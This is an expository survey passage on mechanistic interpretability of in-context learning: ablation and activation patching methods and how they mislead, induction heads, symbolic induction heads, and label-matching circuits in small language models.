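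A state may contain information that no later layer uses. That information may be left over from the input or be a by-product of another computation. The same is true of attention patterns. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes two heads in the first layer of a transformer for tables. Their attention was equally concentrated, but only one of them had a large effect when ablated.

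Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested this on a recurrent model with 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear probes detected violations of the Sudoku rules with about 88 per cent accuracy, and whether the model had found a valid path through a maze with up to 96 per cent. The researchers then removed each probe's direction from the state $z$:

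$$z \leftarrow z - (z^{\top}\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe's vector, scaled to length one. This step removes the state's component along $\hat{w}$. It had almost no effect on the model's solutions, similar to removing random directions. By contrast, ablating one of the two states at every step lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points.

The state clearly mattered, but the probes had not found the part that mattered. This doesn't quite prove that the model didn't use information about the rule violations, since it could have stored that information in several directions and used ones the probes had missed.

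Rodrigues and Kang also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a version of the model trained by a different method, removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy by 29.64 points, but removing 50 random features lowered it by 29.63, so the drop doesn't show that the most active features matter more than others.

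### Five kinds of intervention

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it impairs the behaviour. It is sufficient if supplying its normal output restores the behaviour while the rest of the model runs on an input that would not produce that behaviour. Common interventions differ in which of these properties they test.

| Intervention | What researchers do | What a large effect supports |
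|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Replace a component's output with zero or its average | Necessity |
| Patching into the clean run | Copy in a state from a changed prompt | Necessity |
| Patching into the changed run | Copy in a state from the clean prompt | Sufficiency |
| Attention masking | Block attention between chosen positions | Necessity of that direct route |
| Steering | Add a direction to the residual stream | Sufficiency |
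| Deleting context | Remove part of the input and run the model again | Necessity of that part of the input |

When researchers ablate a component, replacing its output with the average is usually better than replacing it with zero, because zero may be an abnormal value for that component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how much this can matter. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 when a statement is true and 1 when it is false, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero pushes it past the value for "false", to twice the normal distance from neutral, instead of removing its signal. Researchers can also test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient to produce a behaviour by ablating everything else. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) reports such an experiment on a protein model.

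In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, save an internal state from one run, and insert it at the same place in the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most cases, because it lets researchers choose which piece of information to change.

Take the prompt with invented labels from the first section, and let the score be the log-probability of "bar" minus that of "foo". The following numbers are invented. On the clean prompt the score is 3.0, and on a prompt with changed examples it is −1.0, so the model now prefers "foo". When the researchers copy the output of eight heads from the clean run into the changed run, the score rises to 1.0. The fraction of the effect that these heads carry is

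$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{changed}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{changed}}} = \frac{1.0-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)} = 0.5$$

Eight random heads from the same layers might raise the score only to −0.8, a fraction of 0.05. The eight chosen heads are therefore sufficient for about half the effect. Accuracy would have been misleading, because the patch changes the answer from wrong to right. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer differences between log-probabilities for this reason. They note that adding 2 to one token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

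Now suppose the researchers patch in the other direction, from the changed run into the clean one, and the score falls only from 3.0 to 2.6. The heads can supply half of the effect, but the model loses just a tenth of it without them, which can happen if other heads carry the same information. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough. With an AND gate, which needs both inputs, restoring one input does nothing, while disrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Researchers who patch in only one direction can therefore miss parts of a circuit.

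Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used patching to test for sufficiency. The language model Gemma 2-2B had to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens in which the third token repeats the first. With one example, it was right 17 per cent of the time. When Wessel copied the outputs of three groups of heads from a run with ten examples into the run with one, accuracy rose to 88 per cent. Patching only the last group, which retrieves the answer token, gave 67 per cent. A component can thus restore much of a behaviour by passing on a result that earlier components computed.

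**Steering.** Wessel also combined head outputs from ten-example runs into one vector and added it to a prompt with no examples. Accuracy rose from 1 to 86 per cent, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.5 per cent. When Wessel added the vector but ablated the retrieval heads, accuracy dropped to 13 per cent, so the vector was sufficient only with those heads in place. Because Wessel had multiplied the vector by 25, the result shows what later heads can use, which may not be what they normally receive. Gao and Gao avoided this problem by steering at the strength the model itself produces, which they measured as the difference between two matched prompts.

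**Attention masking and deletion.** To mask attention, researchers set the weights from one position to another to zero. This blocks the direct route, but information may still get through indirectly. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, point out that every cache entry after a passage has already absorbed some of its content. To measure what the passage contributes, researchers must delete it and let the model compute its states again from the rest. If the context $D$ consists of a part $G$ and a remainder $R$, the value of $G$ for predicting an outcome $Q$ is

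$$\Delta_G(Q) = \log_2 p(Q \mid D) - \log_2 p(Q \mid R)$$

The result is in bits. A value of 1 means that the passage doubled the probability of the actual outcome.

Deletion also changes the length and format of the input, so Chlon and Huang compare it with deleting irrelevant content of the same form. One of their models receives points on the surface of a chair and predicts which places lie inside it. Deleting 300 points that covered a particular feature raised the model's loss on that feature by 17.66 bits per prediction. Deleting 300 points from an unchanged part of the chair raised the loss by 0.001 bits. More context can also make predictions worse. Adding eight groups of points that missed the feature raised the model's loss there from 4.99 to 9.06 bits.

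Deletion can show that a model depends on its examples, but not whether it uses them to retrieve a stored task or infer a new rule.

### How interventions mislead

**Backup components.** An ablation may have little effect because other components make up for the loss. In the small language model GPT-2, three heads help complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

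Gong and colleagues looked for such backups by measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grew after they removed the three main heads. Ranking the heads by this increase identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage they caused, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups did not simply respond to any damage of that size.

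Ahmad and colleagues argue that many apparent backups are counterweights, which oppose the main signal even in the intact model, rather than components that switch on when something fails. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair. When the researchers weakened the main signal in steps in four language models that judged statements true or false, most of the components they studied responded roughly in proportion, with no sudden jump. Since a counterweight's effect can also grow after an ablation, Gong and colleagues' ranking doesn't settle which account is right. On either account, a small effect from ablating one component is poor evidence that the component is unimportant.

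A patch can put a model in a state it never normally reaches, by combining values that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. If researchers take the first coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, they get $(r, r)$, which is about 41 per cent farther from the origin than the circle's edge. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it may activate a pathway that natural inputs never use, and the output may still be the one the researchers expected.

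Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions depended on the pathways. On a pronoun task, two standard measures of how far a patched state lay from natural ones did worse than guessing at identifying these interventions, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. A better test was to hold every later neuron within its natural range and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This test had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

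The problem seems rare in some unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30 per cent for one method that uses training to search for an effective direction.

A simpler control replaces the patch with a random vector of the same length. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), the random vector also led to the right answer in 20.7 per cent of the cases where the original patch had. In those cases, the right answer evidently did not depend on the particular content of the original state.

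**Correlated groups of heads.** *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, warns that a patch can move correlated variables together. Heads with different functions may also overlap, so removing one type removes part of another, as with the heads Yin and Steinhardt studied. Ablating random heads from the same layers for comparison shows whether the choice of heads matters. In sentence labelling, Gao and Gao found that ablating six named heads had no more effect than ablating six random ones.

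Researchers can separate kinds of information that occur together by changing the prompt a patch comes from. Wessel's runs with ten examples contained both the rule and particular tokens, so in one control the patch came from a prompt with the same rule but entirely different tokens. Patching the heads thought to carry the rule then worked just as well in Llama 3.1-8B, but kept only 69 per cent of its effect in Gemma. The heads in Gemma therefore seem to carry some information about the tokens as well as the rule.

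**Patches that must succeed.** If two prompts differ only in their labels, copying the keys and values at the label positions from one run into the other, in every layer, always reproduces the first prompt's answer. All other positions have the same input in both runs, so after the patch they compute exactly what they would have with the other labels. Gao and Gao point out that this holds for any transformer, so it is not evidence of how a particular model works. A patch in only some layers can fail, which makes its result informative. In the model SmolLM3-3B, swapping the labels changed the score by 5.55 nats, and patching nine layers reproduced 2.94 nats of that change.

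Copying a whole state just before the output has a similar weakness. Han and colleagues replaced the state before a model mentioned one candidate with the state before it mentioned another. The model then named the second candidate in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement came from a random position and 0.3 per cent when it was noise of the same size. These controls show that the effect depended on the candidate. But Han and colleagues concede that such a result is close to what one would expect, because a state just before a word has to contain what the model needs to produce it. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases.

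## Copying what followed before: induction heads

One of the simplest rules a model can take from a text is that whatever followed a word before will probably follow it again. Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which repeats the name "Dursley". During a short period early in training, their models became much better at completing the name when it recurred. They also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A model that recited the book from its weights would not make this mistake. The mistake comes from a pair of attention heads, the second of which is called an induction head.

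### How the two heads work together

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs", with each word as one token. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the previous token into the current position's residual stream. It writes the copy in different directions from the current token, so neither overwrites the other. The position of "Dursley" then holds both "Dursley" and a record that "Mrs" came before it.

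In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, the second "Mrs", and its keys from the record at each position of the token before it. The best match is therefore the position of "Dursley", which follows the first "Mrs", rather than the position of the first "Mrs" itself. The value at that position carries the token "Dursley", so the head's output raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

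The weights contain only the operations of recording, matching and copying, which work for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens shown twice. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying).

They also found signs of a different arrangement in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. In this arrangement, the earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position number. The later head adds one to the number and attends to the resulting position.

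### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, a key depends only on the token at its position and on the position itself. The key at "Dursley" therefore contains nothing about "Mrs". A first-layer head could match the second "Mrs" with the first, but it would then copy "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

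$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a share between 0 and 1. With this change, the key at "Dursley" can contain "Mrs" without an earlier layer. One-layer models, which had shown little in-context learning, now developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier in training.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that an ordinary one-layer transformer would have to be very large to do the same job. Their proof uses sequences of the form

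$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \,\ldots\, e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

Each $f$ is a 0 or a 1. One $e$ is a question mark and the rest are 0. The sequence ends in another question mark, so the right answer is the bit that followed the earlier question mark.

In a one-layer model, the keys and values at the $f$ positions are the same wherever the earlier question mark is. The $k$ bits therefore reach the final position only through a few sums, which don't depend on which bit is the answer. Since any bit could be the answer, the sums must preserve all $k$ of them. But with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits of precision per number, the sums can carry only about $hmp$ bits, so $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

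A two-layer transformer can implement an induction head with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length, and its numerical precision only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives an explicit construction and notes a similar limit on one-layer models for checking nested brackets. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough for heads that match the last several tokens instead of just one.

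### From copying to counting

In the sequence A B A C A B A, the first three A's are followed by B, C and B. An induction head that attended only to the latest match would predict B. If it attends equally to all three matches, its output averages the values there, giving two thirds B and one third C, the proportions in which B and C have followed A. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) calls heads that compute next-token probabilities this way "statistical induction heads", and reports that they form in transformers trained on Markov chains.

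Gibson and colleagues worked out the circuit in detail for the Markov-chain models described in the first section. Each chain had ten states and a random table of transition probabilities. They drew $K$ tables before training, with $K$ between 8 and 1,024 in their main experiments. They then trained the model only on sequences of up to 256 states from those chains. The model had two layers, each with one attention head and one feed-forward block.

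For a chain drawn afresh from the same distribution, the ideal generalising predictor gives state $\tau$ after the current state $\mu$ the probability

$$\hat{\pi}(\tau \mid \mu) = \frac{m_{\tau\mu}+1}{n_{\mu}+10}$$

where $m_{\tau\mu}$ is the number of times $\tau$ has followed $\mu$ so far, and $n_\mu$ is the number of times anything has. As in the urn example, this amounts to counting with one imaginary observation of each possible outcome. After A B A C A B A, it gives B a probability of 3/13, C 2/13 and each of the other eight states 1/13. With more data, these probabilities approach the observed proportions.

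With 128 training chains, the ideal memorising predictor neared its best performance after about 100 states, while the generalising predictor needed about 10,000 to perform comparably.

### The generalising circuit and its two parameters

After training on many chains, the model made predictions that came close to this formula, including on new chains. To understand how, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified transformer without feed-forward blocks. Its prediction is a weighted mixture of four paths through the attention heads. They trained it on new chains each time. Most of its attention parameters stayed at zero, but two grew.

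The first, $\delta$, sets how strongly the first head attends to the previous state. The second, $\beta$, sets how strongly the second head favours positions whose record matches the current state. Leaving out the constants that make the weights add up to one, the attention from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ is

$$A^{(1)}_{i \to j} \propto \begin{cases} e^{\delta} & \text{if } j = i-1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad A^{(2)}_{i \to j} \propto e^{\beta r_j}$$

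where $r_j$ is the share of position $j$'s first-layer attention that fell on states equal to the current one. If $\delta$ is very large, $r_j$ is 1 where the current state came immediately before position $j$, and 0 elsewhere.

In A B A C A B A, every position except the first has a predecessor. Three of these six follow an A and three don't. With $\beta = 0$, the second head attends equally to all six and returns their frequencies, which are one half A, one third B and one sixth C. With $\beta = 3$, each position that follows an A gets about 20 times the weight of each one that doesn't. The head then returns 0.635 for B, 0.317 for C and 0.047 for A, already close to the true proportions among the successors of A, which are two thirds B and one third C.

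The first head has to be selective too. At the end of a sequence of 256 states, it would put 37 per cent of its attention on the previous state if $\delta = 5$ and 99 per cent if $\delta = 10$. When its attention is less selective, the records mix earlier states together, and the second head has little to match.

Gibson and colleagues measured the corresponding attention patterns in the full transformer. In the generalising models, the first layer attended mainly to the previous state, and the second mainly to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The memorising models' first layer also attended to the previous state, but their second layer averaged over the whole sequence to identify the chain.

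To check that later layers use what the heads retrieve, Gibson and colleagues also ablated the connections between components. The input to a later block is the sum of earlier blocks' outputs, and each term can count as a separate connection. They counted 23 connections, treating queries, keys and values separately.

They ran the model on 512 sequences and saved the vector that passed along each connection. Then they replaced one connection's vector with its average over the sequences and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections whose normalised importance was above 0.25.

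Because one connection can compensate for the loss of another, the researchers also removed all the rejected connections together and tried adding or removing individual ones. As a result, they dropped one connection from the generalising circuit and added another. Removing any connection from the final circuit moved the predictions further from the original model's, and adding any other improved the match only slightly.

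In the textbook version of the circuit, the second head should be able to take its query and value directly from the token vectors and its key from the first head's output. In the trained model, all three came mainly through the first feed-forward block, which may clean up the pairs of states before the second head compares them. The second feed-forward block converted the proportions returned by the attention head into the logarithms that the final softmax needs. The matching and averaging were the same as in the simplified model. One-layer models never learned to use pairs of states.

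### The claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues made the much broader claim that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large language models. They defined in-context learning as the fall in a model's loss as it gets further into a text, and they counted heads that match similar tokens, as well as identical ones, as induction heads.

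"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers during training, measuring in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it roughly stayed. Induction heads formed in the same period. When the researchers made these heads easier to form by mixing each token's key with the previous token's, the gap grew earlier too. In small models without feed-forward blocks, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

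For large models they mainly had correlations and examples. A 13-billion-parameter model read lines such as "purple frog: 2" and "March snake: 0", where the number depended on whether the first word was a colour or a month and the second an animal or a fruit. One of its induction heads directed about 65 per cent of its attention from the colons to earlier lines of the right category, even though the words differed. The researchers graded their own evidence as follows:

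| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its full-scale models. It also acknowledges that other circuits combining several heads might form in the same period as induction heads and account for part of the improvement in in-context learning.

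**Training with extra copying.** Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether more practice at copying leads to better in-context learning. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on ordinary text alone and others on ordinary text mixed with short copying exercises. In the basic version, an exercise was 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, an exercise came before about half of the ordinary texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size received the same amount of computation.

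On standard few-shot benchmarks, the exercises made almost no difference. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing which of several words comes first alphabetically, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text did best. Its loss on ordinary text was also about 0.06 nats lower, though this may be partly because the exercises took the place of ordinary text.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the strongest induction heads, which at these sizes meant one head per layer, and compared the effect with ablating equally many random heads. The table gives the relative change in performance on the simple tasks, in per cent:

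| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | With copying exercises: induction heads | With copying exercises: random heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

They conclude that the exercises strengthened the visible signs of induction without making the models depend on it more, perhaps because the exercises created several interchangeable heads. This conclusion best fits the two smaller model sizes, where the exercises made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text showed earlier and stronger signs of induction and also depended on it more.

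Removing random heads improved one model by 17 per cent, which also shows how noisy the measurements are. With the random effect subtracted, the middle-sized model depended more on its induction heads after the exercises, not less. In every row, though, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random ones. The models still kept most of their performance without their induction heads, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the 2022 claim, although backup heads may have made up for part of the loss.

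*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that the presence of induction heads does not reliably show how important they are. All eight small language models it tested had a head with a prefix-matching score between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Ablating the highest-scoring head clearly reduced copying in three models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family.

**Training with less copying.** Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did the reverse by training a 1-billion-parameter model with a loss that left out every token it could have predicted by repeating an earlier pair, which was 31.7 per cent of the training tokens. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than that of a normally trained model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had practically no effect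 on copying. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy was 93.5 per cent with random exclusions, 93.7 per cent with no exclusions and 13.3 per cent with the predictable tokens excluded.

The researchers then gave both models 34 tasks that copying alone can't solve, such as supplying "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing two other countries with their capitals. Average accuracy was 19.5 per cent for the model with less copying and 20.6 per cent for the normal one. In some of these tasks, an example could have the same answer as the question. When the researchers excluded such examples, the model with less copying scored 22.1 per cent and the normal one 15.1 per cent. Some of the normal model's success had evidently come from repeating answers it had just read.

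These accuracies are low, the main comparison uses one training run per model, and the treatment weakened induction without removing it. Still, the results count against the idea that a model must become good at copying before it can learn to do other few-shot tasks. They are weaker evidence about inferring new rules, since naming a capital requires only task retrieval.

Şahin and colleagues also explain why the 2022 evidence looked so strong. When they measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens on all text, the normal model improved suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had found. The sudden improvement disappeared when they used only tokens that copying couldn't predict. The original score had mostly measured copying, which helps with a large share of ordinary text.

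*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in three trained models that confirm the division Yin and Steinhardt found. Ablating induction heads harmed the loss score more than ablating function-vector heads, whose outputs carry information about which task to perform. The damage from ablating induction heads was greater later in the text. Few-shot performance fell more when function-vector heads were ablated. Induction heads therefore seem to account for much of what Olsson and colleagues measured, but for a smaller part of few-shot learning.

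### Matching roles instead of tokens

Some rules require a model to match a pattern whose tokens differ each time. Suppose a prompt contains the lines "river lamp river" and "stone cup stone", followed by "glove moon". The next word should be "glove", but an ordinary induction head copies what followed an earlier "moon", and this prompt has no earlier "moon".

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this problem in Llama3-70B. Each prompt followed the pattern ABA or ABB, with randomly chosen tokens and two complete examples. The model was right 95 per cent of the time. The researchers propose that it solves the task with three groups of heads, similar to those that Wessel patched in Gemma:

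1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third token of each example to the earlier token that equals it. They copy where that token stood in the example and largely leave out which token it was. The second "river" thus gets a record that it has the role of A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the third token of each complete example and retrieve its role. For this prompt, they predict that an A comes next.
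3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that has this role in the unfinished example, "glove", and copy it.

To identify the first two groups, Yang and colleagues patched between prompts in which the same token had different roles. One prompt might contain "river lamp river" and end in "glove moon", while the other contains "lamp river river" and ends in "moon glove". The first follows ABA and the second ABB, but the right answer to both is "glove". If the patch carries the role B into the first prompt, the model should answer "moon". That isn't the right answer to either original prompt, so the patch can't produce it just by copying the second prompt's answer. To identify the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens.

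They then ablated the heads in each group, starting with those that had the largest patching effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they instead ablated, for each of these heads, the head in the same layer with the smallest patching effect. They had to ablate almost all the heads to get the same result, which shows that the original drop didn't come merely from removing many heads in those layers. However, choosing the heads with the smallest effects is a less demanding control than choosing random ones, and the experiment used only 20 prompts.

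Symbolic induction heads are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across all the model's heads, the patching effect had a correlation of only 0.13 with the usual prefix-matching score. Its correlation with a measure of function-vector heads was 0.82, which suggests that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are largely the same.

The roles are not completely abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the first two groups across prompts and found that they were similar mainly where the roles matched, but also to some extent where the tokens matched. This agrees with Wessel's finding that patches in Gemma lost part of their effect when the tokens changed.

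The random tokens rule out stored answers but not task retrieval, as in the copying tests of Niu and colleagues. There were only two possible rules, so the model may have learned both in training and used the examples only to choose between them.

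## A memory of labelled examples inside the prompt

In the prompt with invented labels from the first section, a line about cold soup and a rude waiter ends in "bar", and the last line is about not wanting to go back to a place. An ordinary induction head could not connect the two lines, because it matches tokens and they share hardly any. To answer "bar", the model has to recognise that both lines are complaints and find the label that followed the earlier one.

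Researchers had located parts of this process before Gao and Gao traced it from the examples to the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that the label words collect information about the examples in early layers and that later layers read it from those words. Blocking attention from the label words to the preceding text in the first five layers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, clearly changed the answers, but blocking it in the last five had almost no effect. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, found that, with "foo" and "bar" as labels, intervening in 1 per cent of the heads lowered accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 per cent. They suggested that these heads' values carry the labels, while their queries and keys measure how similar the new sentence is to each example.

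In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) described in-context learning as a three-step process. The model encodes each sentence at the token just before its label, copies this encoding into the label token, and then retrieves the labels of examples similar to the new sentence. When they masked attention from the final position to all the labels in Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points from 68.6 per cent. Removing the examples altogether lowered it by 17.9 points, so some of the examples' benefit must have reached the answer by another route.

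### Separating the label from the class

Gao and Gao studied Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B, language models with three to four billion parameters each. In their account, each label token becomes an entry in a small memory. The residual stream at a "foo" token already holds the label's identity, and heads in the middle layers add the class of the sentence before it, such as "pleasant". At the arrow after the new sentence, later heads compare that sentence's class with the class at each label token and copy the labels whose classes match. Attention uses keys for comparison and values for copying, so if the account is right, the class should act through the label tokens' keys and the label through their values.

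They scored each prompt by subtracting the log-probability of the wrong label from that of the right label, in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the odds in favour of the right label by about 2.7, so at a score of 2 nats the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

In one experiment, exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt lowered Qwen's score for the original answer by 7.18 nats. Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer must reproduce such a change in any transformer, so only narrower patches are informative. On prompts with twelve examples, patching only the values in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86 per cent of the effect. In the eight heads that most sharply picked out matching labels, patching the values lowered the score by 2.16 nats, whereas patching the keys raised it by 0.56.

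In the other experiment, Gao and Gao kept the labels but replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that "foo" might now follow a complaint. With six examples in the prompt, this lowered Qwen's score by 2.87 nats, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 18. Patching the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. Gao and Gao attribute this to the keys, but their results table lists the patch as keys and values together. The same eight heads as before provide cleaner evidence. Patching their keys lowered the score by 0.55 nats, while patching their values raised it by 0.10. The effect of the keys is in the predicted direction, but it is only about a fifth of the total effect.

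In Llama, changing a sentence moved the answer by only 0.23 nats. Patching the keys and values in either layers 7 to 13 or layers 14 to 20 moved it by 0.15 nats, while patching the first or last seven layers had almost no effect. This fits the idea that the class reaches the label token in the middle layers and that later heads read it before the final layers.

As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence in Qwen's prompt with a different one of the same class and length. The score changed by only 0.08 nats, and no patch from that prompt moved it by more than 0.06. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how a result can be misread without such a control. One head in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer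 by 1.21 nats. But copying from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying something about the prompt in general rather than transferring the operation.

The heads that write the class into the label tokens were harder to identify. About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 produce most of the effect, and none accounts for more than 5 per cent of it. They include the six named heads from the section on interventions, which mattered no more than random heads when ablated. The evidence for what the label tokens hold is therefore stronger than the evidence for which heads put it there.

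Writing the class into the label tokens also seems to need several layers. Gao and Gao tested SmolLM3 on tasks it could not do by itself. They added the class direction to the label tokens by hand, while also steering the class of the new sentence. Adding the direction at one layer raised the score by 0.37 nats, and spreading the same total over four layers raised it by 0.56. When they doubled the total, the gain from one layer fell to 0.20 nats, but the gain from four rose to 0.69.

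### Matching the new sentence

About ninety heads in Qwen look up the labels. Gao and Gao call them readers. Each reader spreads its attention over the whole prompt with a softmax, so the weights must add up to one even when nothing matches. In these models, the attention then goes mostly to the first position in the prompt, known as the attention sink.

Suppose a prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ follow sentences of the right class. If each matching label gets an attention score of $L$ and each other label a score of 0, the share of attention on the matching labels is

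$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + c}$$

where $c$ stands for the sink and all other positions. Take four labels, two of them matching, with $L = 3$. If the sink has a score of 5, $c$ is about 148 and the matching labels get 21 per cent of the attention. If the sink's score falls to 2, $c$ is about 7 and they get 81 per cent.

The formula follows directly from the softmax, but Gao and Gao had to test whether $L$ and $c$ stay the same for a given head when the prompt changes. They fitted both constants on prompts with twelve examples and two to six classes, and the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. The same constants predicted the share fairly well on prompts with one example per class, with median errors of 0.07 and 0.04. The constants failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13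 and the formula predicted too much attention for over 90 per cent of the heads. A head has a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, which is divided among more labels as they are added. For example, one head in Qwen put 18 per cent of its attention on six matching labels and 19 per cent on nine.

The class of the new sentence also has to reach the final arrow, and in Qwen two heads account for a large part of this transfer. Replacing the new sentence with one of the other class lowered the score by 1.33 nats. Copying only these two heads' outputs from the changed run into the original run lowered it by 0.53 nats, compared with less than 0.05 for random pairs from the same layers. The direction the two heads write is almost unrelated to the one that marks the class at the label tokens, so the readers' query and key matrices evidently translate between the two. In SmolLM3 and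 Llama, this step involves more heads.

### A signal that some label has repeated

The model gave the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six. It had no trouble with a label that appeared only once as long as the other labels in the prompt repeated, so seeing each label more often does not fully explain the improvement.

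Gao and Gao therefore compared pairs of four-example prompts that differed only in whether labels repeated or were all different. A single direction in Qwen's residual stream at the final arrow separated the two kinds. When they added this direction at its normal strength to prompts without repeats, the sink's score in three readers fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels, as in the example with $c$ above. Random directions changed it by at most 0.2 nats. The gap between matching and non-matching labels widened much less, by 0.34 to 0.48 nats, so the signal mainly reduces attention to the sink. Leaving attention on the sink when this signal is absent is probably useful in ordinary text, where an arrow seldom follows a list of labelled examples and copying a label would usually be a mistake.

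Part of the signal comes from sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 that attend from a label to earlier copies of the same label. Ablating them moved the signal about halfway to its value for prompts without repeats, while ablating sixteen random heads hardly moved it. Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from. They also found that only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passes through the queries of the twenty readers they tested.

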